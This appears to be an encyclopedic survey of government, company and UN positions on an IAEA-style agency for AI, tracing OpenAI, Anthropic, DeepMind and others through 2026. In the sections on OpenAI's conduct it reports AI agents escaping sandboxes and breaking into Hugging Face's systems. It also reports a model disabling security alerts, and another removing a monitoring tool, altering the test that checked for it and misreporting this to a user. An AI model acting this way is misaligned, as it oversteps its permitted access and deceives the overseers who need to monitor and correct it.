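# Government, company and UN positions on an IAEA-style agency for AI

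## What people mean by an IAEA for AI

Since 2023, company executives, governments and United Nations officials have argued over whether artificial intelligence needs an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would do something comparable for AI. Most proposals focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA's inspection regime the most frequently cited model for international AI governance.

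People who use the phrase "IAEA for AI" often want different things. Some want an office that writes technical standards, while others want inspectors with the right to enter data centres. Telling these proposals apart takes some knowledge of what the IAEA does and the limits of its powers.

### What the IAEA does

The IAEA shares nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees that it won't be used for weapons. Its founding statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. A country that wanted a reactor could ask the agency for fuel, equipment and expertise, and in return it accepted checks on the project. The statute was also meant to bring in the leading nuclear powers from the start, so it could take effect only once eighteen states had ratified it,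 including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

At first the IAEA checked only projects it had assisted and activities that states volunteered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, requires every state that joins without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty also recognises these states' right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

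The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. They accept inspections only voluntarily and only at selected facilities. Some developing states do not want to see this inequality repeated for AI.

The IAEA calls its system of declarations, inspections and monitoring "safeguards". AI companies also use the word for protections in their own products, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so a speaker could mean either.

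Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. They compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the material and take environmental samples. They also leave cameras and tamper-proof seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The IAEA explains that routine inspections under the standard agreement cover only the points in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. An optional supplement called the Additional Protocol gives inspectors much wider access, from uranium mines to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. Inspectors need that access to find what a state has left out of its declaration. The agency learned this in Iraq, where it uncovered a covert weapons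 programme in 1991. It began developing stronger measures in 1993, according to the US Department of Energy (2021).

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals. For 2024, it concluded that 75 states had kept all their nuclear material in peaceful use. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

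When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the offending state to correct the violation and informs the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials back, and the full membership can suspend the state's rights in the agency. Beyond that, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the IAEA has no authority to act and only supplies information to the Security Council and member states. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, the same five nuclear powers, can veto them.

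The IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors also need access to sites. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict and had since resumed it only at the Bushehr power plant. It had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025.

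### Five functions behind one phrase

A speaker who calls for an IAEA for AI may want any mix of five functions.

| Function | What an AI body would do | Nearest IAEA practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Gather and weigh evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose | Exchange of scientific information among members |
| Standard-setting | Write common rules or tests for safe AI | Nuclear safety standards, which apply to projects the agency assists and elsewhere at a state's request |
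| Incident reporting | Receive and share reports of AI accidents and misuse | An emergency centre that operates around the clock |
| Verification | Check, as an outside party, that a state or company is keeping a commitment | Safeguards inspections |
| Enforcement | Impose a cost on whoever breaks a commitment | Loss of assistance or membership rights, and referral to the Security Council |

The functions further down the table require states to give up more. Governments need to do little more than read a scientific assessment, but verification requires them to let outsiders near military and commercial secrets, and enforcement requires them to agree to penalties in advance. The label "IAEA-style agency" fits a body that can at least verify, rather than one that only advises or hosts talks, because the IAEA is best known for verification.

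Other lists divide the work differently. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) sets out six possible functions for an AI agency. It is a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. Five of the six functions correspond roughly to rows of the table. The other is promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI, which resembles the technology-sharing half of the nuclear bargain. Sharing is not a form of control, so it is not among the table's five functions, and a government may well want it without accepting inspections.

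People can mean very different things by "an IAEA for AI". A digital minister might use the phrase to call for an agency that ensures a model which passes a safety test in one country passes it everywhere. The head of an AI company might use it to argue that nobody should train the most powerful models unless outside inspectors can check how they do it.

The minister wants an agency that sets standards. A small office could do that alongside existing standards organisations, without sending staff into data centres. The executive wants verification, which needs an agreed rule to check against, legal access to buildings and records, inspectors who understand what they find, and somebody ready to act when they report a violation. A government could sincerely support the minister's proposal and oppose the executive's.

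Neither speaker mentions a treaty, although most countries' duty to accept IAEA inspections comes from the NPT. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore treats an "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI" as separate institutions. Someone can want international inspectors for AI without wanting the second, a nonproliferation-style regime that would restrict who may hold the technology. Such regimes usually leave those who already have a dangerous technology in a stronger position.

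Speakers who prefer a different model tend to name one of three other bodies:

- The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, stands for a panel of experts that assesses the evidence and has no power over anyone.
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, stands for a joint research centre in which countries pool money, talent and equipment.
- ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, stands for common safety standards that national regulators apply, with loss of market access for those who fall short.

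Researchers have proposed AI versions of all of these. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats CERN as a model for a joint project on AI safety research. Many authors also combine models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found several proposals for hybrid structures with functions drawn from the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO. The institution a speaker names therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, which functions they want.

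### How to read a position

A quotation in favour of an IAEA for AI is weak evidence on its own, because its weight depends on who said it and how they said it. A minister's speech, a signed declaration and a vote at the UN commit a government to very different degrees. A company founder may be giving a personal opinion. The UN Secretary-General can propose an agency and call meetings about it, but member states would have to create it. The Advisory Body's members included people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but all served in a personal capacity, and the body's report states that its language implies no endorsement by their employers.

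A speaker's position also depends on which of the five functions they support and whom those functions would bind. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, even where a private company runs the reactor. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and an agency could oversee them in at least two ways. It could inspect the companies itself, or it could check that each government supervises the companies on its territory, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Under the second arrangement, an international inspector might never enter an AI laboratory. A company that accepts direct inspection concedes far more than one that wants governments to coordinate their rules, though both may say they favour international oversight.

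Many supporters also attach a condition. They want the agency "eventually", or once rivals agree to join, or when AI crosses a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers a duty or a decision. The Advisory Body's position was also conditional. It did not recommend an agency in 2024, but it wrote that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". That position is neither support nor opposition. If a condition is vague, an actor can keep saying it has not been met, so it matters who would decide. Silence about a function should not be read as rejection, for example when a government praises a scientific panel but never mentions inspections.

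Conduct is probably the best test of how seriously a government or company means a statement. Governments can fund an institution, vote for it or open their own facilities to it. Companies can let outside experts examine their models before release, and can support or resist laws that would require this. If a company asked for global inspectors while lobbying against a milder audit law at home, its commitment to the inspectors would be in doubt. Inaction is harder to interpret. For example, a small state with no frontier developer has nothing to open to inspection, and may be able to offer only its vote and money.

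### From May 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA-like body for the most powerful AI systems in May 2023. By the middle of that year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, several academics, companies, states and world leaders had proposed one, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In December 2023 the UN Advisory Body's interim report suggested tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance" (UN, 2023), but its final report in September 2024 stopped short of recommending an agency. That same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring UN meeting without power to bind, held its first session in September 2025, and Guterres described plans for a Scientific Panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence. That week the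 White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). A year later, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate touched on AI, and the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier systems. Kratsios again warned against a drift toward global governance, while coalitions of like-minded states pursued their own efforts and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. As of December 2026, the UN had a panel and a forum for AI, but no global body had the power to inspect an AI developer.

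## OpenAI's support for an international agency and its changing conditions

OpenAI has supported some kind of international body for AI since May 2023, but its leaders have described that body in very different ways. In 2023 they wanted one with the power to inspect AI systems and restrict their use. In September 2026 they publicly asked for common standards that each government could adopt or ignore. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that he still favoured something like the IAEA.

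### The 2023 proposal

Altman initially called for a new US agency to license the development of large-scale AI models. He made the proposal to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, where he also backed safety standards and audits, Quartz reported. At the same hearing he cited the IAEA as evidence that countries could agree on international rules, and he suggested that the United States could lead the effort because of its influence over the supply of AI chips.

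Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short OpenAI post on the international side of the problem. By "superintelligence" they meant future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

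The three founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems eventually. Any project above a certain threshold, which could be based on a system's capabilities or on resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely they were deployed and set the level of security around them. The founders suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make the idea workable.

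The founders did not specify the threshold, who would set it, or what would happen to a company or country that refused inspection. Under their proposal, companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits, because the founders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The agency would therefore not have overseen ChatGPT or any other AI product on sale in 2023. The founders also wanted individual countries, not the agency, to decide questions such as what an AI should be allowed to say.

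OpenAI's founders expected companies to adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily before individual countries put them into law. In the same post, they raised the possibility of a worldwide agreement, backed by the agency, to limit how fast frontier AI could improve each year. OpenAI returned to that idea in 2026.

### A looser commitment from 2024 to early 2026

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that an IAEA for AI was only one potential model. He listed others, including a network of national AI safety institutes and a body like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. Neither the institutes nor ICANN had the power to inspect an AI developer. Altman also framed the article around a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, and argued for a coalition led by the United States. Such a coalition would be quite different from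 the IAEA, whose members include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China.

Altman's position on domestic rules changed more sharply. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

Altman made the nuclear comparison again at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances changed. "Coordination" could mean anything from regular talks to inspections, so it is hard to tell which of the five functions he meant.

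### From a power to slow AI to voluntary standards

OpenAI published a fuller plan in June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One goal would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could catch up. A coordinated slowdown would probably require verification, since each developer would want to know that its rivals had slowed down too. Altman and Pachocki did not mention inspections or give a timetable.

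In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki committed OpenAI to building an automated AI researcher. They expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder wrote that this sat "somewhat awkwardly" beside the call for a power to slow down. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard research problem on which humans will need AI's help.

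OpenAI's warnings became more urgent in September. On 6 September Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He did not believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Three days later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to push for compatible international approaches to measuring AI capabilities, preserving human control, and determining when development should slow or stop.

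OpenAI's detailed proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, came on 21 September and asked for much less than its 2023 post. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models. The company was especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The effort would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, and through national industry bodies. It would build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Kenya.

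OpenAI suggested standards in three areas:

- how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, including how much research happens autonomously inside a company
- how to keep humans in charge, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity

OpenAI stressed that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether and how to write them into law. The company compared the arrangement to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

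Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. His specific requests were modest by comparison. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents. Governments could grant all three without admitting inspectors or agreeing to penalties. A stronger request was unlikely to be well received, since President Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI.

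Altman was apparently more ambitious in private. In October he described three possible endgames for AI to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives the details:

- Governments could create an international regulator similar to the IAEA.
- The main AI labs could merge, or do their frontier research through one joint institution that supplied models to the participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, although Hassabis's own recent proposal is much milder.
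- One company could pull so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, or in Altman's phrase melt their GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He named this plan after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used the image as an extreme example and had not advocated it.

Altman preferred the international regulator and thought the third plan was very bad. He said that OpenAI had to decide within the next year which path to promote. This suggests that, more than three years after the founders' post, the company preferred an IAEA-style agency but had no settled plan for establishing one. The account comes second-hand from two people familiar with the meeting, so its exact wording deserves little weight.

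On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards in place.

The two executives also suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI regards as its closest approximation of a model's IQ (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for it, or say who would check that labs obeyed and what would happen to one that didn't. In 2023 they had named an authority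 to do the checking, but had been less specific about how to measure AI.

The table places these proposals on the five functions. A dash means that the function was not among OpenAI's known requests.

| Proposal | Scientific assessment | Standard-setting | Incident reporting | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' post, May 2023 | – | Yes | – | Yes, through inspections, audits and tests | Partly, through limits on deployment |
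| Company plan, June 2026 | – | Yes | – | – | Unclear: the body would enable a coordinated slowdown |
| Standards proposal, 21 September 2026 | Yes, through common measurements | Yes, but governments choose whether to adopt them | Yes | No mandatory review before release | No licences or approvals |
| Security Council, 23 September 2026 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Staff meeting, October 2026 (reported) | – | – | – | Yes, if the regulator resembled the IAEA | Unclear |
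| Essay, 30 November 2026 | Yes, through a shared measure of capability | Yes | – | Developers must prove safeguards, but to whom is unclear | – |

### OpenAI's argument for shared rules

OpenAI's case for an agency starts from its founders' 2023 argument that the benefits of superintelligence are so large, and the cost of building it is falling so fast, that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime. Even that might fail. If that is right, overseeing a few frontier projects is less intrusive than a ban. It also leaves smaller companies and most open-source developers alone, which Lehane considers important for competition.

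A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the least cautious of them may end up in the lead. A rule that binds everyone removes this disadvantage. Altman and Pachocki made this point in June when they described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape". OpenAI repeated it in November, arguing that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid being left behind.

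OpenAI also appeals to legitimacy. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them. Lehane complained that frontier labs largely set their own safety rules, and wanted democratic standards and independent verification instead.

Starting with measurements and incident reports is defensible. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on AI capability until there is an agreed way to measure it, and governments that refuse inspections today may still agree to share information about accidents. The 2023 post also envisaged starting with voluntary steps.

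Voluntary standards do little about the incentive problem behind OpenAI's argument. If a government ignores the standards, its developers can keep racing, and cautious labs elsewhere still fall behind. OpenAI's reasoning therefore supports a body that can verify compliance and penalise violators. This is close to what its founders proposed in 2023 and well beyond what the company asked governments for in September 2026. US opposition may explain the difference, because a company that wants the US to lead has little to gain from requesting an agency that the US government has already rejected.

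### OpenAI's conduct

OpenAI's early record shows much less enthusiasm for regulation than its 2023 post. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials the year before to soften the draft EU AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. Two days after the founders' post appeared, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then quickly said that it had no plans to go. OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future systems while resisting rules on the products it was selling, which is not quite a contradiction because the founders had argued that existing systems did not need heavy oversight.

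OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with its call for international inspectors. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. In August 2024, OpenAI argued against it on the grounds that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. The bill's audits would have been a much smaller concession than inspections by an international authority.

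By September 2026 OpenAI's position on US law had changed considerably. Lehane called for mandatory federal requirements and listed state laws and bills the company supported, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposal for independent audits in Massachusetts. He also endorsed four more California bills, two of which concern independent assessors and AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi thought the company's policy proposals exceeded expectations but that the details of implementation mattered a lot.

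Lehane's list is OpenAI's own account of its lobbying, and public endorsements do not show what a company's lobbyists say in private. That same week, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that tech companies in general have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him but does not report an example from OpenAI's lobbying in 2026.

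The company's releases have drawn similar criticism. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance, three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. Two days after the essay, it revealed that a still more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It was also speeding up its own research. AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. ABC News noted that later that month both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within a week of calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) responded to the November essay by sarcastically wishing that someone could do something about it.

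Altman's reported remarks to staff explain much of this behaviour. According to Huxiu, he said that OpenAI could not risk falling behind competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for companies or governments to agree on a plan. This is consistent with his public argument, because a company can sincerely want limits on everyone's pace and still refuse to slow down alone, much as a business can support a carbon tax without volunteering to pay one early. But OpenAI could also use this reasoning to justify racing indefinitely, since it can always point out that the others have not agreed yet.

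OpenAI replies that it does slow down alone when safety requires it. Altman told the Security Council that the company had done so before and would do so again, and he denied that it was trapped in a race, ABC News reported. There is some evidence for this. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. It paused parts of its frontier work after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its November essay, OpenAI said that it had also stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

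OpenAI has also begun to report incidents, as it asks others to do. In October it disclosed two cases from earlier that month in which its models had weakened safety monitoring while doing routine work. One model switched off automatic security alerts after misapplying an instruction not to send messages. The other removed a monitoring tool, altered the test that checked for it, and then gave a user an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfactory explanation.

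OpenAI has done less on verification, which is a harder test of its support. It is setting up a US industry body with Google and Anthropic to support independent evaluators inside AI companies, but as of October the body's founders still disagreed over whether it should test models itself. OpenAI decided on the August and September pauses itself, whereas the authority that OpenAI's founders described in 2023 could have imposed restrictions without the company's agreement.

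## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the company critics

OpenAI's main competitors have mostly asked for less than OpenAI's founders did in 2023. Anthropic wants states to be able to verify each other's commitments on AI, but its proposals to the UN did not include a general agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, placed an IAEA-like body last in a long series of steps. Mustafa Suleyman, who later joined Microsoft, wanted only a panel of experts. Other people in the industry think that exaggerated fear is driving the discussion, or that the largest companies stand to profit from it.

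### Anthropic's path from testing to verification

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies. In the speech, published as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), he said he wanted governments to build their own expertise and invest in better ways of testing AI systems. At the time there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, so companies knew far more about their products than the governments trying to regulate them.

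Clark did not propose an agency. He warned that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by good measurements. This is a reasonable objection to creating an inspectorate in 2023, since inspectors could have checked little without reliable tests.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage by securing the AI supply chain and limiting adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of the 1950s that led to the IAEA. However, the IAEA included the Soviet Union from the start, while Amodei's coalition would isolate its strongest rivals until they accepted its terms.

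In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* set out the risks humanity would face as AI became more powerful. Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that he considered AI an existential risk but thought it essentially impossible to slow down, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped.

By June, Amodei wanted binding rules at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he modelled them on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks. He again proposed an international coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules while each nation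 kept "full authority over its own affairs". National regulators would do the checking, and countries outside the coalition would lose access to chips.

Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that more aggressive regulation might then be necessary. He did not say what the measures would be or what level of capability would trigger them, and he thought it would be a mistake to get ahead of the evidence.

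The Toda Peace Institute objects that such a coalition doesn't match the risks Amodei describes. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. The institute also argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Amodei hopes every country will eventually join, but a coalition that denies chips to China would have difficulty persuading Beijing to admit its inspectors in the meantime.

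In September Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which countries and companies could take in any order:

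- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

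Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators could see much more than a visiting inspector, including how a company trains its models. But a voluntary arrangement leaves the company free to choose its evaluators and end their access, so Amodei also wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Le Grand Continent described the commitment as the first unilateral one by an AI lab, but modest.

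### How narrow agreements differ from a general agency

Amodei made three proposals to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The first was for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for systems that would let states evaluate frontier AI and verify that others were keeping their commitments. The third was for common standards for testing models and a system for notifying other countries of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reported that Amodei thought the Council should consider these risks, as well as economic or technology ministries.

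These proposals cover four of the five functions, leaving out enforcement. At the same meeting, Altman asked for standards and incident reporting but not verification.

A narrow agreement bans one act, and the states that sign it can check compliance themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, without an international agency. A general agency would have permanent staff and a broad mandate, and might address new dangers without a new treaty each time. Governments are likely to find the narrow agreement easier to accept because they know in advance what they are giving up.

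In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, Semafor reported. They warned that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on many biotechnology questions.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans these weapons, however they are made. But it has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Another ban without verification would therefore add little, so Amodei's second proposal matters more than his first. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) had already dismissed calls for an agreement on AI and bioweapons as "disconnected from reality".

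Verification would also be harder than the narrow subject suggests. Terrorists do not sign treaties, so states would need to check that AI developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, block harmful requests and protect the models from theft. Outside inspectors would need access to the same models and company records that a general agency would want to see, so a narrower search might not reduce how much they could see.

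A bioweapons agreement would also not address loss of control, one of the dangers that led Amodei to support a slowdown. The common tests and incident notices he proposes would address it, but neither would stop a developer from going ahead after a bad result.

Over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which would not require an agency either.

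### Hassabis's sequence and the "Demis" plan

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that he would start with something like the IPCC and follow it with a CERN for AI safety. Eventually there might be an equivalent of the IAEA that audits AI projects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which researchers at his company had helped to write a few months earlier, covered a similar range of institutions.

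The order makes sense because governments are more likely to accept an audit if they already agree on the dangers and the tests. But Hassabis did not say what would trigger each step, so the process could stop at the first one. The UN has since created a panel of scientists, but he did not specify in his 2023 proposal how long such a panel should work before the world needs auditors.

In early 2025 Hassabis described a more ambitious version, a "CERN for AGI" that would be an international collaboration on the most advanced AI research. An institute like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects, and a technical equivalent of the UN would let many countries decide how to use the results. Verification, previously a distant possibility, was now part of the initial design, and the joint research centre would work on AGI itself instead of studying safety.

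This is probably the origin of the plan to merge leading labs, which Altman reportedly called the "Demis" plan. A merger would make verification easier because inspectors would have fewer projects to watch. It would also concentrate great power in one organisation. Hassabis's 2025 proposal was for an international collaboration, not a merger of American companies. In 2026 Google has been working with OpenAI and Anthropic on an industry standards body, which is much less ambitious.

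### Microsoft and the companies that have said little

In October 2023, before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman ran the start-up Inflection AI. That month, he and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Independent experts would regularly assess what AI could do, what risks it posed and what was likely to come next. Suleyman and Schmidt thought governments needed this shared understanding before they could regulate well.

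In May 2023, Microsoft supported licences for highly capable models, to be issued by a new US agency. Its most recent proposal, a draft code of conduct for its own models published in September 2026, ranks human control of the models above their capability, according to *THE Journal*. Microsoft has no known current position on whether an international body should be able to inspect AI developers.

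Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called in November 2023 for an independent "referee" to observe the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. He and Altman quickly backed Amodei's essay in September 2026, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) cited their support as a sign that the idea was gaining ground. Supporting a slowdown does not commit Musk to international inspections, and xAI has no known position on them.

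Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against even an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He would presumably like an international inspectorate less, though Meta has no known position on one. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers of open models, also have no known position, and they did not sign the voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft, Meta, xAI and others made in Seoul in May 2024. Their silence could reflect indifference or reluctance to speak before their government does.

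The table shows which functions each leader wanted an international arrangement to perform. A dash means the leader is not known to have requested that function.

| Proposal | Scientific assessment | Standard-setting | Incident reporting | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, July 2023 | Yes, through better tests | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Suleyman and Schmidt, October 2023 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
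| Hassabis, October 2023 | Yes | – | – | Perhaps one day | – |
| Hassabis, early 2025 | – | – | – | Yes, of unsafe projects | Unclear |
| Amodei, June 2026 | – | Yes, within a coalition | – | By national regulators | Partly, by denying chips to outsiders |
| Amodei, 23 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by states | – |

### The case against the large companies' proposals

OpenAI's agents attacked Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, but he still warned the Security Council against letting fear drive decisions about AI. Xinhua reported his view that science-fiction imagery, and language that makes AI sound human, could frighten the public.

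Delangue thinks the biggest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers could have better systems than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries could leave everyone else behind. If he is right, an agency could make the problem worse by allowing only a few approved developers to build the strongest systems. That would protect their lead, much as the NPT left five countries with nuclear weapons. Delangue would prefer to spread capability through open-source tools. He still wants stronger global standards for disclosing AI incidents, and he suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

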